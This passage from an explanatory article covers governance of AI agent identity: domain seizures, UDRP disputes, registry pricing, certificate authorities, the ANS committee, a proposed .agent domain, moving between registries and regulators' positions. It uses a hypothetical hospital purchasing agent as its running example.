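Other seizures were mistakes. US officials seized the music blog dajaz1.com in November 2010 over alleged copyright infringement and returned it more than a year later without bringing charges. In February 2011, they seized mooo.com, a domain under which the public could create subdomains. About 84,000 subdomains stopped working for up to several days, and visitors saw a notice about child pornography. A platform that runs purchasing agents for hundreds of hospitals under one domain would expose all of those hospitals to the same kind of error.

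### Who gets a disputed name?

Anyone who registers a name under .com or most other endings agrees to the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which ICANN adopted in 1999. A trademark owner can use it to take a domain away from somebody else without going to court. The owner has to prove that the domain is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith.

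The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, handles more than 6,000 such cases a year. The basic fee is $1,500, the registrant has 20 days to respond, and a decision usually takes about two months. Complainants win the great majority of decided cases, partly because many registrants never respond. A few early cases show how panels apply the tests:

| WIPO case | Domain | Outcome |
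|---|---|---|
| D1999-0001, World Wrestling Federation v. Bosman | worldwrestlingfederation.com | Transferred. The registrant had offered to sell the name to the company. |
| D2000-0003, Telstra v. Nuclear Marshmallows | telstra.org | Transferred, although the registrant had never used the site. |
| D2000-1532, Springsteen v. Burgar | brucespringsteen.com | Denied. The operator of a fan club site kept the singer's name. |
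| D2000-0505, Barcelona City Council v. Barcelona.com | barcelona.com | The panel ordered a transfer, but in 2003 a US appeals court ruled for the company that held the name. |

The Telstra case is useful for agent registries because they contain many entries that seem inactive. The panel treated inactivity combined with a false identity as bad faith, so a complainant doesn't always have to wait until someone misuses a name.

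The Barcelona case shows why court review matters. A registrant that loses a domain dispute has ten business days to file a lawsuit. If it does, the registrar leaves the domain with the registrant until the court decides.

ANS names contain domain names, so this procedure applies to them too. If St Anne's had rights in a trademark, it could win `st-annes-pharmacy.example`, and the fraudster's agent would then fail the registration authority's next check of domain control. No established tribunal hears disputes over a name in the style of NANDA's index, such as `urn:agent:st-annes`.

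The UDRP covers only disputes over the choice of name. It couldn't help a hospital whose entry a registration authority had revoked by mistake, or one that a rating service had confused with a bankrupt hospital in another town. A two-month process is also far too slow for an order needed the next day.

### Who controls the price?

A hospital can't easily change its domain name once its suppliers know it, so whoever runs that part of the DNS can raise the price and lose few customers. Verisign's contract for .com therefore limits increases to 7 percent a year in the last four years of each six-year period. Operators tend to charge as much as such a limit allows. Verisign took all four increases between 2021 and 2024, raising the wholesale price from $7.85 to $10.26, or about 31 percent.

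Competition for the right to run a domain can do more. Verisign's contract normally renews without a tender. When Colombia put .co out to tender in 2020, its government's share of the revenue rose from about 6 or 7 percent to 81 percent. Before then, most of that money presumably went to the operator.

ICANN removed the price limits on .org in June 2019. Five months later, the nonprofit that owned the .org registry agreed to sell it to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, for $1.135 billion. ICANN blocked the sale in April 2020, after California's attorney general objected and thousands of nonprofits protested. A registry operator's promise to stay nonprofit or charge low fees is more reliable if someone else must approve any sale of the registry.

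### Free entry and one very large CA

Until 2015, most websites had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt, run by a US nonprofit, then began issuing domain-validated certificates free and automatically. Let's Encrypt reports that the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections rose from below 30 percent to about 80 percent in five years. Other factors contributed, including browser warnings about unencrypted sites, but a certificate authority that charged $50 could hardly have brought in millions of small websites.

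By late 2025, Let's Encrypt was often issuing ten million certificates a day. W3Techs, which surveys the technology websites use, found that year that Let's Encrypt served well over half of the sites whose certificate authority (CA) it could identify. Let's Encrypt's share of newly issued certificates isn't comparable, because a CA whose certificates last 90 days issues more per site than one whose certificates last longer.

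Large certificate authorities (CAs) have some protection from the rules. In February 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it rechecked CAA records, the DNS records that name a domain's permitted CAs. The rules required it to revoke about three million certificates within five days. It revoked 1.7 million and left more than a million in place, because their owners hadn't replaced them and revocation would have broken their sites. No browser maker stopped trusting Let's Encrypt. This was probably the right decision, since Let's Encrypt had reported the bug promptly and the remaining certificates expired within three months. A small CA would have been taking a bigger risk by leaving certificates in place.

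The danger of a dominant CA is limited because its customers can leave. Let's Encrypt uses ACME, which other CAs also support, so a website can often switch by changing a few lines of configuration. An agent registry with free, automated entry would probably grow as Let's Encrypt did. Its customers could leave safely only if the registration procedure were a shared standard and wholesalers also accepted entries from competing registries.

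Politics can still split the certificate market. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several Western certificate authorities (CAs) stopped serving sanctioned Russian banks, and Russia set up a state CA. Russian browsers such as Yandex trusted it, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari didn't.

### What has the ANS committee settled?

GoDaddy employees currently hold three of the five seats on the ANS steering committee. Sugue reports that Ken Huang, who led the original design and runs DistributedApps.ai, looks forward to joining.

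In April, Courtney and colleagues left four questions to a future paper on governance: how to allocate names, what to charge, who arbitrates disputes, and who looks after the root CA. The seven documents the Linux Foundation announced in November cover naming, registration, publication in the DNS, the log, monitoring and authentication. None of them covers fees, appeals or custody of the root key, so the most important questions for a hospital that has lost its entry still seem to be open.

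ICANN's handling of the DNS root key is an example of settled rules for controlling a trust anchor. ICANN keeps the key in special hardware at two sites on opposite sides of the United States. Staff can use it only at scheduled, broadcast ceremonies, and only if at least three volunteers from the internet community bring their physical keys. These rules prevent an employee from signing a false root alone, though they don't ensure that ICANN's decisions are wise.

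ANS's supporters use the phrase "neutral governance" most often. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, uses it, as does Karl Mehta of TrustModel.ai, one of the eleven supporters. Mehta's company is already tying its trust scores to ANS identities. The Linux Foundation can provide open meetings, a published specification and a limit on how many seats one company holds. According to Le Fil IA, the reference software has an MIT licence, so anyone may copy it and start a competing registration authority.

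But all of this governs only the specification, not admission decisions. If GoDaddy's registry refused St Anne's, the hospital could complain to a committee on which GoDaddy has a majority, and nothing published so far requires the committee to hear the complaint.

### Companies that sell names propose names

GoDaddy, Verisign, Infoblox and Identity Digital all back a DNS-based design. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes another from Elliot Noss, a former head of the registrar Tucows. CircleID reports that Identity Digital has spun off its project, DNSid, as a company called Known.

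Bladel's slides made the commercial appeal of ANS fairly plain. In them, Bladel forecast more than a billion agents by 2030, compared with about 350 million registered domain names, and asked registries and registrars to build ANS into their services and champion it at ICANN. Agents can share a domain, and St Anne's can put thirty under one at no extra cost, so wholesale fees won't reach the roughly $10 billion a year that a separate .com name for every agent would bring in. The extra revenue would come from operators that have no domain yet, and from certificates and registration services.

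Only some parts of ANS are subject to existing governance by ICANN, the IETF and the CA/Browser Forum, although the slides also described ANS as a whole that way. ICANN's contracts cover the hospital's domain, but its bylaws bar it from regulating services that use domain names, which would presumably include an agent registry. The CA/Browser Forum's rules don't apply to the private CA, and the IETF never adopted the draft.

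Still, the need for a domain is a weak objection to these designs. A domain is cheap and doesn't tie the hospital to one cloud provider. The alternatives also have owners who benefit. A GitHub login depends on Microsoft, and an LEI costs several times as much as a domain. People with no domain of their own lose out, because they would have to rent a name from a platform and depend on it.

It is more revealing to ask how much a proposal depends on its proposer once it is running. Noss's project, Groundmark, has no central registration body. The agent signs its request, its key is in the DNS under DNSSEC, and an identity service chosen by the operator confirms the operator's identity. Domain Brief explains that this service must disclose how it checked, which Noss considers the main difference from the other proposals. A wholesaler could then tell whether an identity service phoned the hospital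 or only read its website.

#### A top-level domain for agents

Agent Community, which promotes a competing DNS-based identity scheme, has applied to ICANN to run the .agent top-level domain through a company called Open Agent Registry. It argues that agents' names should not be left to a single company, because "goodwill is not a governance mechanism". Members would propose the rules, within ICANN's requirements, and a separate registrar would carry them out.

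The proposed rules cover who may have a name, how to settle disputes, and what safety standards an agent must meet to keep its name. The same body would then control names and enforce safety, two powers that the DNS mostly keeps separate. If St Anne's lost `st-annes.agent` after a failed safety review, it would lose its address and history as well as its good standing, and every supplier that had stored the name would have to update its records. Marking the agent as unsafe but letting it keep its name would warn the same people and be easier to undo.

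### Can a rejected agent go elsewhere?

St Anne's can move its domain to another registrar and keep the name. With Web Bot Auth, St Anne's keeps its keys on its own website, so if one list drops it, another can add it with a single line of text. Designs without a central operator offer similar freedom.

Moving between ANS registration authorities would be harder. In the April draft, only the agent's name and host name are valid at every authority. Its registration number, its operator's number, and the link to its previous version are valid only at the authority that issued them. A hospital that switched would keep the name `ans://v1.0.0.purchasing.st-annes.example` but start with an empty record at the new authority, unless it had supplied an LEI that let others connect the two records. Because the operator numbers wouldn't match, the new authority also couldn't easily distinguish between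 an operator that had switched and a stranger who had taken over the domain.

Moving its record to a second list does not help a hospital if wholesalers accept only the list that removed it. And if moving is easy for a hospital removed through a clerical error, it is also easy for anyone removed for fraud.

Publishing the reason and date of each removal would help with both problems. A wholesaler could treat "unpaid fee" differently from "stolen key", and a second registry could ask a newcomer why it left the first one. But the accused operator would need a chance to respond, because even a false accusation would stay on its record.

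Warning an operator before removing it gives a thief more time to place orders. It makes more sense to suspend the entry at once and hear the operator's side within a day or so. Suppression, the reversible step that Courtney and colleagues provide, only hides an agent from search services. It would not stop the thief or warn the wholesaler. For incoming calls, a registry needs a "suspended" status that appears in the log entry and in status tokens.

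### What governments have said

Courtney and colleagues write that regulators are "converging on verifiable agent identity as a compliance requirement", citing Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and a request for comments from the US standards agency NIST. Neither supports so strong a claim. The request for comments imposes no requirements. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require one company's agent to identify its operator to another company's software.

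Official positions so far are mostly about other kinds of registration, or are voluntary:

- **NIST** published a concept paper in February 2026 on how existing identity standards could apply to businesses' AI agents. It asked for views and did not propose a national register.
- **The EU's** AI Act requires providers of most "high-risk" AI systems to enter them in a public database, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules. The database describes systems and their providers. It isn't designed to give a wholesaler the key of a hospital's agent, and purchasing software probably isn't high-risk anyway.
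- **Singapore** issued a governance framework for agents in January 2026. It recommends that each agent have an identity tied to someone accountable for it, but companies don't have to follow it.
- **China** makes providers file certain algorithms and public generative AI services with its internet regulator. A filing identifies a service and the company behind it, not each agent that a customer runs.

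None of these measures obliges St Anne's to register its purchasing agent before it calls a wholesaler.

### One root, rival lists or a regulator's register

A single root suits names, because two hospitals can't both own `st-annes.example`, and the DNS already provides that root, but it suits verification much less well. A single verifier for every trade and country would have to understand both morphine licences and taxi permits, and governments would press it to remove their opponents. It would find those demands harder to refuse than ICANN does, because its whole job would be judging operators.

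Rival registries give a rejected operator another place to apply and put some pressure on fees. But they compete more for registrants, who pay them, than for wholesalers, who usually don't, so they have an incentive to approve applicants quickly. Web CAs had the same incentive, and browser makers limited its effect by removing careless CAs. Nobody yet has that power over agent registries. Competition suits ratings better, since a wholesaler can compare several opinions of the same hospital and ignore an unreliable one without much harm.

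For controlled drugs, a regulator's register has a clear advantage because, in most democracies, a public body must have a legal basis for refusing a licence, give its reasons and defend them before a court or tribunal. St Anne's would know which rule it had broken and whom to appeal to. A private registry can usually refuse a customer for any reason its contract allows. To challenge a refusal, the hospital might have to argue that the registry had abused a dominant position, which can take years.

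Regulators can be slow or give in to pressure from the current government, and a small one may not be able to keep a register online overnight. They also cover only licensed trades. The medicines regulator doesn't control who may buy bandages, for example, so private lists are likely to be the only option for most of what St Anne's orders.
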